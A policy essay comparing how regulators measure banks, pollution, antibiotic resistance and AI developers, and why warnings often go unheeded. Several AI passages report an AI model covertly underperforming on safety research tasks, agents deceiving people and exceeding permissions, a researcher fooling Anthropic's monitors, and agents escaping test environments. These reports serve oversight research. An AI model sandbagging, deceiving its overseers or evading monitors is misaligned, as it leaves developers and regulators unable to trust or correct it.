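Measuring carbon dioxide with an infrared analyser doesn't change its concentration. Banks change their behaviour in response to stress tests, but only because managers decide to. An AI system's performance can vary with how testers present a task, whether or not anyone at the company wants it to.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability work, and it did not disclose that its safety work was worse. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have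 been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found the exact cause.

Anyone using only the safety version of these tasks would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. OpenAI detected the gap by changing the description of the tasks and keeping the work the same. Comparing a bank's quarter-end balance sheet with its daily average relies on the same idea. But such comparisons can catch only differences that testers think to look for, and OpenAI ran this one after its staff had noticed odd behaviour.

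Many current methods for monitoring AI depend on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. It also reports that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Because the testers asked for this control, the findings about control don't establish how often models conceal anything in ordinary use.

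They do complicate any indicator that counts worrying passages in models' reasoning. If the count fell from one year to the next, the models might be behaving better, or they might be writing down less of what matters. Keeling would have faced a similar problem if his analyser had slowly lost sensitivity and he had no reference gas to reveal the change.

### Defences and what they cost

Reporting averages is the simplest defence against manipulation by timing. If a bank has $350 billion of assets for 85 days of a quarter and $300 billion for the last five, its quarter-end figure is 14% below its usual level, but its daily average, $347.2 billion, is less than 1% below. The Basel Committee proposed in March 2024 that the importance score should use averages over the year. Banks would have to compile the figures far more often, and an average is slower to show a real change.

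Officials can instead choose a date that banks don't know in advance, as Congress arranged for national banks in 1869. For the Fed's market shock, the date could fall anywhere between October 1 and March 1, and the staff memo proposed a wider range. Figures from an unexpected date may be rougher. The Bank Policy Institute raised this problem when the Fed proposed starting the main stress test from September figures instead of December ones, because taxes and pay are still estimates in September. The equivalent for AI is a test that looks like ordinary work, and such tests become harder to build as systems get better at recognising them.

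Selective reporting is easier to detect when tests are listed before anyone knows the results. US law has required companies to register most drug trials since 2007, so outsiders can at least see that a trial is missing. A similar register for AI tests would have shown all 27 versions that Meta tested. But it would also show competitors what a developer was working on, and it could not reveal a test that nobody ran.

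Outsiders can measure a hazard without relying on the reporting party, but only if someone pays for the work and the hazard leaves traces they can reach. Most traces of dependence on a chatbot are on the developer's own computers. Auditors can look inside a company, but the company usually pays them. Ernst & Young, which had approved Lehman's accounts, paid $10 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by New York State, without admitting wrongdoing. The state said the firm had earned more than $150 million in fees from Lehman.

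A fine deters manipulation only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If manipulation saves a company $100 million and one case in five is caught, the fine must be more than $500 million. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate car owners. Large fines also make companies more reluctant to report their own mistakes, and they deter only what the law forbids. A bank that shrinks its balance sheet every December may not be breaking any rule, so regulators who want a representative figure have to change how they measure it.

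## Who can be compelled to hand over the data?

Regulators can change how they measure banks only because the law obliges banks to answer them. A bank's loans and debts leave hardly any trace outside its own books and those of its customers, so outsiders without legal powers learn mostly what the bank chooses to publish. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide without such a law because emitters can't stop anyone from sampling the air. Researchers likewise traced CFC-11 to eastern China without having to ask factories for their records. People who count resistant infections need more cooperation, since they rely on hospitals to test patients and report the results, and countries join the WHO's global system voluntarily.

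Similarly, only an AI developer knows how many AI agents it runs inside the company, what they have permission to do and how often a person checks their work.

### Reports for dates that banks couldn't predict

US national banks have had to report their balance sheets to the federal government since the 1860s. At first each bank reported its position on the first Monday of January, April, July and October. In the 1868 *Report of the Comptroller of the Currency*, Comptroller Hiland Hulburd, who supervised these banks, objected to the fixed dates. He wrote that because banks knew the date, they could make "the amplest preparation" and were careful to show the full cash reserve the law required.

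Speculators knew the date too. They worked together to make paper money scarce just when banks needed to hold plenty of it, which pushed down the prices of stocks and bonds. Hulburd complained that ordinary businesses then had to borrow at ruinous rates or go without. He proposed asking banks for five reports a year, each about a day that had already passed.

Congress agreed within four months, passing *An Act regulating the Reports of National Banking Associations* on March 3, 1869. The act gave a bank five days after the Comptroller's request to send its balance sheet. The president or cashier had to swear to it, and three directors had to sign it. The bank also had to print it in a local newspaper at its own expense. If the Comptroller had doubts about a particular bank, he could demand a special report.

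A late bank owed $100 for each day of delay. The average national bank had about $260,000 of paid-in capital, so refusing for a year would have cost it 14% of that. The fine was also easy to collect, because banks kept government bonds at the Treasury as security for the notes they issued, and the Treasury could deduct the fine from the interest on those bonds.

The calls did not remain a surprise. According to *First Call*, a Time article from the 1930s, the Comptroller had come to issue them at the end of each quarter until 1931. The U.S. Code's *Reports to Comptroller of the Currency* still allows a request about "any past day", but banks now file these *call reports* for the last day of every calendar quarter, so they know the date in advance, as they did in 1868.

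The Comptroller also printed the banks' balance sheets in an annual report to Congress, which historians still use. Correia, Luck and Verner's *Historical Call Reports* (2026), compiled from those annual reports, contains 370,977 balance sheets from 14,286 national banks between 1863 and 1941. The records are good; Liberty Street Economics' *Insights from Newly Digitized Banking Data, 1867–1904* (2023) reports that assets equal liabilities in more than 99% of the earlier balance sheets. Correia, Luck and Verner's *Failing Banks* (2025) combines these records with modern reports and finds that banks typically had growing losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding before they failed.

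Even when reporting is compulsory, figures from different years may not be comparable. The printed tables for 1905 gave a single figure for all deposits, which seems to include some money that banks owed one another. The series jumps that year, but the jump does not represent a rush of new savings.

### Public balance sheets and confidential loan records

Today's call reports cover each bank's assets, debts and income, and anyone can read most of each report online. For the Federal Reserve's stress test, large banks send far more detailed returns, with monthly data on individual mortgages and credit card accounts and quarterly data on individual business loans of $1 million or more.

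The Fed keeps those records confidential but publishes each bank's projected losses by type of loan. An investor can learn what a bank might lose on its credit cards without seeing any customer's account. The public has to trust the Fed's arithmetic, which is one reason people dispute whether it should publish its models. But the arrangement shows that a regulator can collect very sensitive records and still publish useful figures about named firms.

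### A subpoena power and a blind spot in the repo market

The Office of Financial Research can require reports from any financial company, including hedge funds that no bank supervisor oversees. It can also issue a subpoena under the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*, but only after its director finds in writing that the office needs the data and that it has consulted the company's main regulator. If the company refuses, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt. The office must also use data that other agencies already hold whenever possible, so companies don't have to report the same thing twice.

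Regulators were slow to get repo data even after they had the power to demand it. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, it had repos and similar deals with 75 firms, many of which reportedly did not know how much it had borrowed in total. The deals were private contracts between two parties, and no clearing house recorded them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council called for permanent collection of repo data in 2016. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), regulators still could not see much of the market when repo rates jumped in September 2019, or when trouble in Treasury bonds spread to repos in March 2020.

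The office ran a pilot in 2022, proposed a rule in January 2023 and adopted it in May 2024. After an extension, some firms had until June 30, 2025 to comply, according to the timeline in its *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*. That deadline came nine years after the council's request and 27 years after the hedge fund's collapse.

The rule limits the cost by covering only firms with more than $10 billion of this borrowing. The office expected about 40 firms to report each day and to account for more than 90% of the market. But a threshold can miss small but dangerous exposures. The office cites a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman Brothers' debt, less than a tenth of the threshold, when investors ran from it in September 2008. The office expects its coverage to drop to between 56% and 75% once another rule moves most repos backed by Treasury bonds into clearing houses.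 Regulators will be able to see those repos elsewhere, but the repos that stay outside clearing houses will tend to be riskier.

Most of the 30-odd letters about the proposal supported it. Some warned that even market totals could reveal a firm's positions if the office published them too soon or in too much detail. The office replied that it would publish only anonymised, aggregated or otherwise masked data. It may share the raw records with the council's member agencies. Those agencies must protect the records at least as well as the office does, and they need the council's permission to pass them on.

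A legal power also lasts only as long as the agency that holds it. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to all but eliminate the Office of Financial Research, arguing that it duplicated the council's work. Government Executive reports that the provision failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it could not be included in that year's budget bill. The office reports that regulators wrote its data standards into seven rules in fiscal 2024 and none in fiscal 2025, and it attributes the drop to the administration's deregulation policy.

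### Millions of European reports that could not be added up

European regulators obtained the legal power and the data much sooner, but then found that they could not combine what they had collected. Since February 2014, companies in the EU have had to report their derivative contracts every day to databases called trade repositories. More than 100 public authorities can use the data. Agostoni, Calabrese and colleagues describe the experience of staff at the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board in *A small step for EMIR, a giant leap for transparency*.

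At first the repositories used different formats and hardly checked what companies sent them. A common format for passing the data to regulators arrived only in November 2017. Nearly a decade after reporting began, the staff still had to do a lot of manual cleaning before they could add up the figures.

A single mistake can badly distort a total. Suppose 1,000 contracts are worth €100 million each, for a total of €100 billion. If one company adds three zeros to one contract, the total almost doubles, to €199.9 billion. An analyst may not be able to tell whether a risk has grown or somebody has made a typing error. Deleting every unusual value would also remove the unusually large positions that regulators are looking for.

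Under the European system, both parties to a contract must report it if both are in the EU, so regulators can check one report against the other. The reports have often failed to match. The trade publication Risk.net obtained figures through a freedom of information request and reported them in *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. For early 2021, the EU's markets regulator found that about 47% of open derivatives, or some 20 million, had no matching report, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Says Data Quality Needs to Improve*. The regulator also estimated that companies had failed to report at least 3.2 million open derivatives at any one time during 2020.

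Agostoni and colleagues mostly blame companies that do little to check their data before sending it. The regulators also contributed by starting without a common format. Collecting imperfect data may still have been better than waiting, since the failures showed which checks were necessary. But the ten-year struggle is a reason not to expect a new reporting law to produce a usable indicator within a year or two.

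### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over AI developers. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are obeying the law. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself, and lets the Commission request access to the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

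When the Commission decides which models should face the Act's strictest rules, it can consider how many people and businesses use them. But the Act does not provide for usage figures to be collected regularly, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers a developer's internal tests, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Commission may soon have to take a position on this. Reuters reported on December 4 that it plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

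California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Most of its duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

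The California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The requirement therefore covers the behaviour of autonomous systems, but only after something has gone badly wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires safety frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

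The federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) therefore questions whether the system is voluntary in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it is, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

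| Law or policy | Safety plans and incidents | Internal deployment | Regular figures on usage or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Disputed before a model is on the market | No, though the Commission can request data to check compliance |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of risk assessments | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Mainly through safety plans | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Possibly through audits from 2028 | No |
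| US framework of June 2026 | No fixed public requirement | Access to models before release | No |

None of these measures includes an equivalent of the call report, which banks must file every quarter whether or not anything has happened. California's summaries come closest, but each one summarises the developer's own assessment, and developers don't have to count the same things.

The state penalties are also light for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as large a share of revenue.

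### What four companies showed METR

Because companies don't have to report figures, the best evidence about the AI agents they use internally has come from voluntary access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored agents and what had gone wrong.

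METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered what agents were able to do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

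METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software did not see the researcher's notes. METR says monitors that read the notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so the same attack would be very hard for a model that has to write out its reasoning. This may change, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

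METR could produce these findings because it was able to examine incidents and attack a working monitor. A survey of users could not have produced them, and asking companies to describe their policies would not have been enough. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), companies chose from a list of statements about the safety testing they require before using a model widely in-house. These answers show only what companies say their rules are.

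The companies controlled some of what the public learned. METR wrote each of them a private report, and they could then approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, according to Backlist's repost of the announcement, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. They could also have refused to take part. Developers that did not participate may have weaker safeguards, so the findings can't be assumed to apply to the whole industry. METR also relies on companies for access to models and for research computing credits, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

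The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents large AI developers, sees advantages in informal arrangements. It distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings, in which a company might tell a government about a new capability or early test results. It describes these briefings as "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". A company may well reveal a half-understood problem more readily in a private briefing than in a legal filing. But a series of measurements requires the same figures every time, including those the company would rather not share.

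### When the missing examples matter

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks. For one review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, and METR commented on the redactions (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). For another, Anthropic supplied an internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR revised the second review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report. It published both versions and explained the differences, so readers could see how the exchange had affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

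Anthropic was candid in parts of its next risk report, published on August 14, 2026. It disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models while filters against bioweapons were off, and it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Few outsiders could have discovered that the filters were off or that the agents were unmonitored.

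Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave little of the credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

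Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could have reached too favourable a view. Confidential access corrected this only because METR could publish its changed opinion, though not the examples.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

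Anthropic had a plausible reason to keep some details private. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data. A published list of ways to disable a monitor could help a hacker or a future model. This is a good argument against publishing the list, but a weak one against giving it to a regulator that can protect it. The regulator would need strong security, since files from several developers would attract attackers.

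Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Competitors could learn a lot from how many agents a company runs and what work they do. Regulators usually collect each firm's figure in confidence and publish a total, but firms can infer more from a total when there are only a few of them. Suppose four developers' agents work 50, 30, 15 and 5 million hours in a quarter, and the regulator publishes the total of 100 million. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 30 million and learn that the largest has at most 70 million, which is 40% above the true figure. If the two smallest had only 3 and 2 million hours, that upper limit would be 55 million, only 10% above the true figure.

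Statistical agencies withhold totals that would let one firm estimate another's figure too closely. A regulator could also wait a few months before publishing, or publish a range instead of an exact figure. Each precaution makes the indicator less useful to the public, but the regulator can still act on the full data.

User privacy is a stronger objection to handing over AI data than most bank data, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. A regulator measuring dependence rarely needs the conversations themselves. The developer can classify them on its own computers and report only counts, as some companies already do in published usage studies.

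Even a count can reveal something about one person if someone compares two versions of it. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise. If each person can change a count by at most one, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε (epsilon), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. That hardly affects a count of 40,000 people who let an agent spend money without approval, but it makes a count of 4 almost meaningless. Each additional count of the same people weakens the protection, so a quarterly series needs more noise than a single survey.

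These methods protect users but don't prove that the company classified the conversations correctly. Somebody would still have to audit a sample, which costs money and brings back part of the privacy problem. Revenue thresholds like those in the state laws spare small companies the expense. But saving money on definitions and checks at the start can leave regulators paying for years to clean up the data, as happened with European derivatives.

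Compulsory reporting may also discourage monitoring, because a developer that must report every incident it finds can report fewer by looking less. Suppose one company reviews a random 20% of its agents' work and finds 4 serious incidents, while another with the same amount of work reviews 80% and finds 12. The second company reports three times as many incidents, but dividing by the share reviewed gives estimates of 20 at the first company and 15 at the second, so the second probably had fewer.

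A law could remove much of this penalty by requiring companies to report every quarter how much work they reviewed and how they chose it, even if they found nothing. The correction works only if the reviewed work resembles the rest. An agent that can switch off its monitor, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, would be most likely to cause trouble in work that nobody reviews.

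## Why have visible warnings often failed to bring action?

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late to prevent its collapse in March 2023, even though the bank had reported the falling value of its bonds every quarter and examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of how it was run. People with authority were also warned about carbon dioxide, the debt boom before 2008 and antibiotic resistance, and did little for years.

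### A forecast for the year 2000

In November 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee gave him a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). Keeling and four others wrote its 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide, which drew on the Mauna Loa record. They estimated that burning fossil fuels would raise the concentration of atmospheric carbon dioxide by 14% to 30% by 2000. The actual rise was 15.5%, according to the Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015). Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes their warning of "marked changes in climate, not controllable through local or even national efforts".

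Johnson responded by calling for more basic research on pollution and more scientists and engineers to work on it. He had already told Congress that February that fossil fuels were steadily adding carbon dioxide to the air. The remedy discussed in the appendix was to spread reflective particles over the oceans, at a cost of about $500 million a year. The appendix did not propose burning less fuel. The United States first limited carbon dioxide emissions from cars in 2010.

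Waiting to cut emissions was easier to defend in 1965 than it looks now, because average temperatures had been flat or falling slightly since the 1940s and climate models were crude. More research was a sensible first step, but nobody said what result, or what concentration of carbon dioxide, would be enough to justify cutting emissions.

### Debt warnings in a calm market

The warnings about debt came from inside the institutions that central bankers listened to. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had shown in 2002 that unusually fast growth in debt often preceded banking crises. In August 2003, Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements argued at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that dangerous amounts of debt could build up while inflation stayed low. They said central banks should sometimes restrain a boom because of the debt alone. Federal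 Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had argued at the same conference a year earlier that officials could rarely identify a bubble before it burst, and would do better to limit the damage afterwards.

In a speech in August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued that fund managers gained a lot from high returns and lost less from poor ones (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). This gave them a reason to take risks that paid well in most years and very occasionally caused a disaster. His example was selling guarantees against default, which is roughly how AIG came to need a rescue in 2008. Credit default swaps, a common form of such guarantees, had grown from about 5% of bank lending to the private sector in 2001 to over 30% in 2004. Several measures also suggested that banks were no safer than before, although they held more capital.

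Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He pointed out that output and inflation had become much steadier over 20 years. Lenders had kept lending between 2001 and 2003, even as share prices plunged and defaults rose. Judging by options prices, investors expected markets to stay calm. Kohn also noted that Japan, which relied on traditional banks, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial economy in the previous 15 years. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided".

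Kohn's reply was reasonable, but most of its evidence could not settle the question, because markets would also have looked calm before a disaster if Rajan was right. Rajan had already anticipated the point about 2001, arguing that a fall in share prices might do less harm than a shock to credit. But Rajan thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" was still small, though greater than before, and admitted that nobody would know whether the worries were serious until something tested the system. Even an official who accepted Rajan's whole argument would not have known when to act or how strongly.

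US regulators proposed guidance on risky mortgages in December 2005. Lenders objected, and the final version did not come out until autumn 2006, after house prices had stopped rising.

### Penicillin for people and for pigs

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, used his Nobel lecture in December 1945 to warn about resistance. He said it was easy to make bacteria resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little of the drug to kill them, and that the same could happen in patients who treated themselves. At one London hospital, Mary Barber found that the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections resistant to penicillin rose from about 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

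Britain did act on part of the warning. A 1947 law made penicillin available only on prescription. But in 1953 Parliament let farmers add small amounts of penicillin and tetracyclines, another class of antibiotics, to animal feed without a prescription, because the drugs made animals grow faster. These low doses were close to the conditions Fleming had described.

By the 1960s, the bacteriologist E. S. Anderson had traced *Salmonella* resistant to several drugs from calves to people. The British government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann, which reported in November 1969. It recommended that farmers not use medically important drugs to speed up animals' growth, and that one body oversee antibiotics for both people and animals. Britain took penicillin and tetracyclines off the list of growth promoters in 1971, but vets could still prescribe them for whole herds. The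 government never created a single oversight body with real powers.

The United States took much longer to act. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to end most use of penicillin and tetracyclines in feed. Farmers and drug companies opposed the plan, and Congress told the agency to wait for more research. The FDA withdrew the proposals in 2011 and instead persuaded drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion. Those sales ended in January 2017.

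### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and its deposits soared during the sector's boom in 2020 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it had promised to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than its accounts recorded, nearly as much as its $15.5 billion in equity. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so most depositors had a reason to withdraw their money.

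The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023, and its Office of Inspector General followed with *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The two reviews give an unusually full record of who knew what.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in the bank's planning for a shortage of cash | Issued six findings but kept its liquidity rating satisfactory |
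| May 2022 | A weak board and an ineffective risk program | Issued three more findings |
| June 2022 | Some of the largest unrealised losses, relative to capital, of any bank | Put its parent company on a watch list |
| From July 2022 | Repeated failures of the bank's own liquidity stress test | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
| August 2022 | Continuing weaknesses in management | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
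| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of the effect of interest rates | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | A briefing for the Fed's board that used SVB as an example | Planned staff training and a session for banks |

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, together about 85% of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. Examiners had scheduled a full review of its interest rate risk for May, and supervisory staff had spent more than seven months working on an informal enforcement agreement that they never delivered. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

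SVB had 31 open findings, about three times the norm for similar banks, but the count did not point clearly to the danger. Many of the findings on the Federal Reserve's list concern computer security. Only one is about interest rates, and it criticised the bank's model, not its bonds. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that it was "shocking" for examiners to miss losses that the bank disclosed in its quarterly call reports. A standard measure of stable funding was also misleading, because it counted SVB's large uninsured deposits as reliable.

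The losses could also seem less worrying because a bank that holds its bonds until they mature gets its money back. Martin Gruenberg, who led the deposit insurer, said in November 2022 that banks had "strong liquidity" and so shouldn't have to sell, but he added that the losses could hurt banks if they did have to sell (ABA Banking Journal, 2022).

Reviewers disagree about why examiners waited. In the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about SVB's technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. A higher size threshold, adopted in 2018, also delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

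A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, rejects deregulation as a cause of the delays, according to preliminary findings reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Starling concluded that staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and were unsure who had the authority to decide.

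Neither review is fully independent. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* notes that Fed staff carried out the 2023 review quickly and with a limited scope. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who had led the deregulation, and noted that Michelle Bowman, who hired the firm, had voted for the deregulation. The Fed had not released Starling's full report by September. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the preliminary findings assess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence.

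The two explanations are compatible. Examiners who expect their superiors to demand more proof have good reason to think inaction is safer. But deregulation can't explain the whole delay, because by 2022 SVB was already under the stricter program for large banks, and it had broken a rule that examiners could have enforced by failing its stress tests. The Fed now requires examination teams to report monthly on any case in which they were unsure whether to act. It has also cut its supervision division by about 30%, which could make it harder to follow up on those reports.

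### Two cases in which officials acted

English hospitals have had to report every MRSA bloodstream infection since April 2001. Reporting alone didn't reduce infections, which rose from about 7,300 in the first year to 7,700 in the year to March 2004. In November 2004, the government set a target of halving them by 2008. It published each hospital trust's figures and sent teams to help struggling trusts. The total barely changed for two years, then fell to about 2,900 in the year to March 2009, 62% lower than in the year to March 2004.

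In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Sheldon Stone and colleagues studied a national handwashing campaign over the same period. They followed hospital trusts before and after each change, with no comparison group. Purchases of soap and alcohol rub almost tripled. Falls in MRSA were most clearly linked to a 2006 law on hospital hygiene and to visits from the government's improvement teams. Bloodstream infections with ordinary *S. aureus* did not fall. The same blood cultures detect both kinds, so hospitals are unlikely to have met the target simply by testing fewer patients.

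The target may not have caused all of the fall in MRSA. In 2011 David Wyllie and colleagues reported that MRSA in Oxfordshire hospitals had started to decline before the hospitals tightened infection control, and that the decline was much stronger for one strain than for another. Invasive MRSA infections that began in US hospitals also fell by about half between 2005 and 2011, without the English target. The target probably helped, since hospitals made large changes to meet it, but nobody can say how much.

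China acted faster on colistin, an old antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections that resist almost all other antibiotics. Chinese farmers fed it to pigs and chickens to speed their growth. In November 2015, Yi-Yun Liu and colleagues reported a colistin resistance gene, *mcr-1*, that bacteria could pass to one another on plasmids. They found it in *E. coli* from about 21% of the pigs they tested at slaughter and about 1% of hospital patients with infections. Eight months later, the agriculture ministry announced that it would withdraw colistin as a growth promoter, and the ban took full effect in 2017.

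In a 2020 study, Yang Wang and colleagues compared samples from before and after the ban on colistin feed additives. Production of the additives had dropped by about 90%. The share of *E. coli* that was resistant to colistin fell from 34.0% in 2015–16 to 5.1% in 2017–18 in pigs, and from 18.1% to 5.0% in chickens. The share of healthy people carrying *E. coli* with *mcr-1* fell from 14.3% in 2016 to 6.3% in 2019.

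This study also had no comparison region, and China was restricting other farm antibiotics at the time. African swine fever devastated pig herds from August 2018, but resistance in pigs had already dropped by then. Still, such a steep fall so soon after a ban on that particular drug is fairly strong evidence that the ban worked. Sulphonamide resistance in Britain had persisted under similar conditions, so China could not have been sure of this result.

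### What was different about the successes?

An obstacle is a convincing explanation for inaction only if it was absent or weaker when officials did act. The table gives rough judgements for all six cases.

| Case | Fixed trigger or target | Cost of acting | Reassuring interpretation | Who had to act | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1965 | None | Very high | Strong | Many governments | Little at first |
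| Debt, 2002–2007 | None | High | Strong | Several agencies | Some |
| Farm antibiotics, from 1969 | None | Moderate | Moderate | Several ministries and agencies | Strong |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes, but it ignored most bond losses | Moderate | Strong | Several supervisors | Some |
| MRSA in England | Halve cases by 2008 | Moderate | Weak | Hospitals, under one department | Little |
| Colistin in China | None | Low | Weak | One ministry | Little visible |

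The lack of a trigger for action explains less than it seems to. China acted without one, and the one that applied to SVB didn't work. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to intervene when a bank's capital ratios fall below set levels, but the ratios left out losses on bonds held to maturity. SVB's main ratio stayed near 15%, more than twice the 6.5% needed to count as well capitalised. A trigger helps only if it is tied to a number that reflects the hazard and somebody enforces it.

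Organised opposition explains the American delay over farm antibiotics well, but it doesn't explain the response to climate warnings in 1965, because the main industry campaigns against climate policy began decades later. Delayed benefits help explain inaction on climate, since the people who pay for emissions cuts may not live to see most of the results. They explain much less of the inaction at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed within a year of the clearest warnings.

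All four failures involved divided responsibility and a reassuring interpretation of the warnings, and neither success did. These two factors reinforce each other, since an agency that shares responsibility can accept the reassuring view and leave the hard decision to someone else. In England, by contrast, a hospital manager could hardly argue that a patient's bloodstream infection was harmless, and infection figures were published under each hospital's name.

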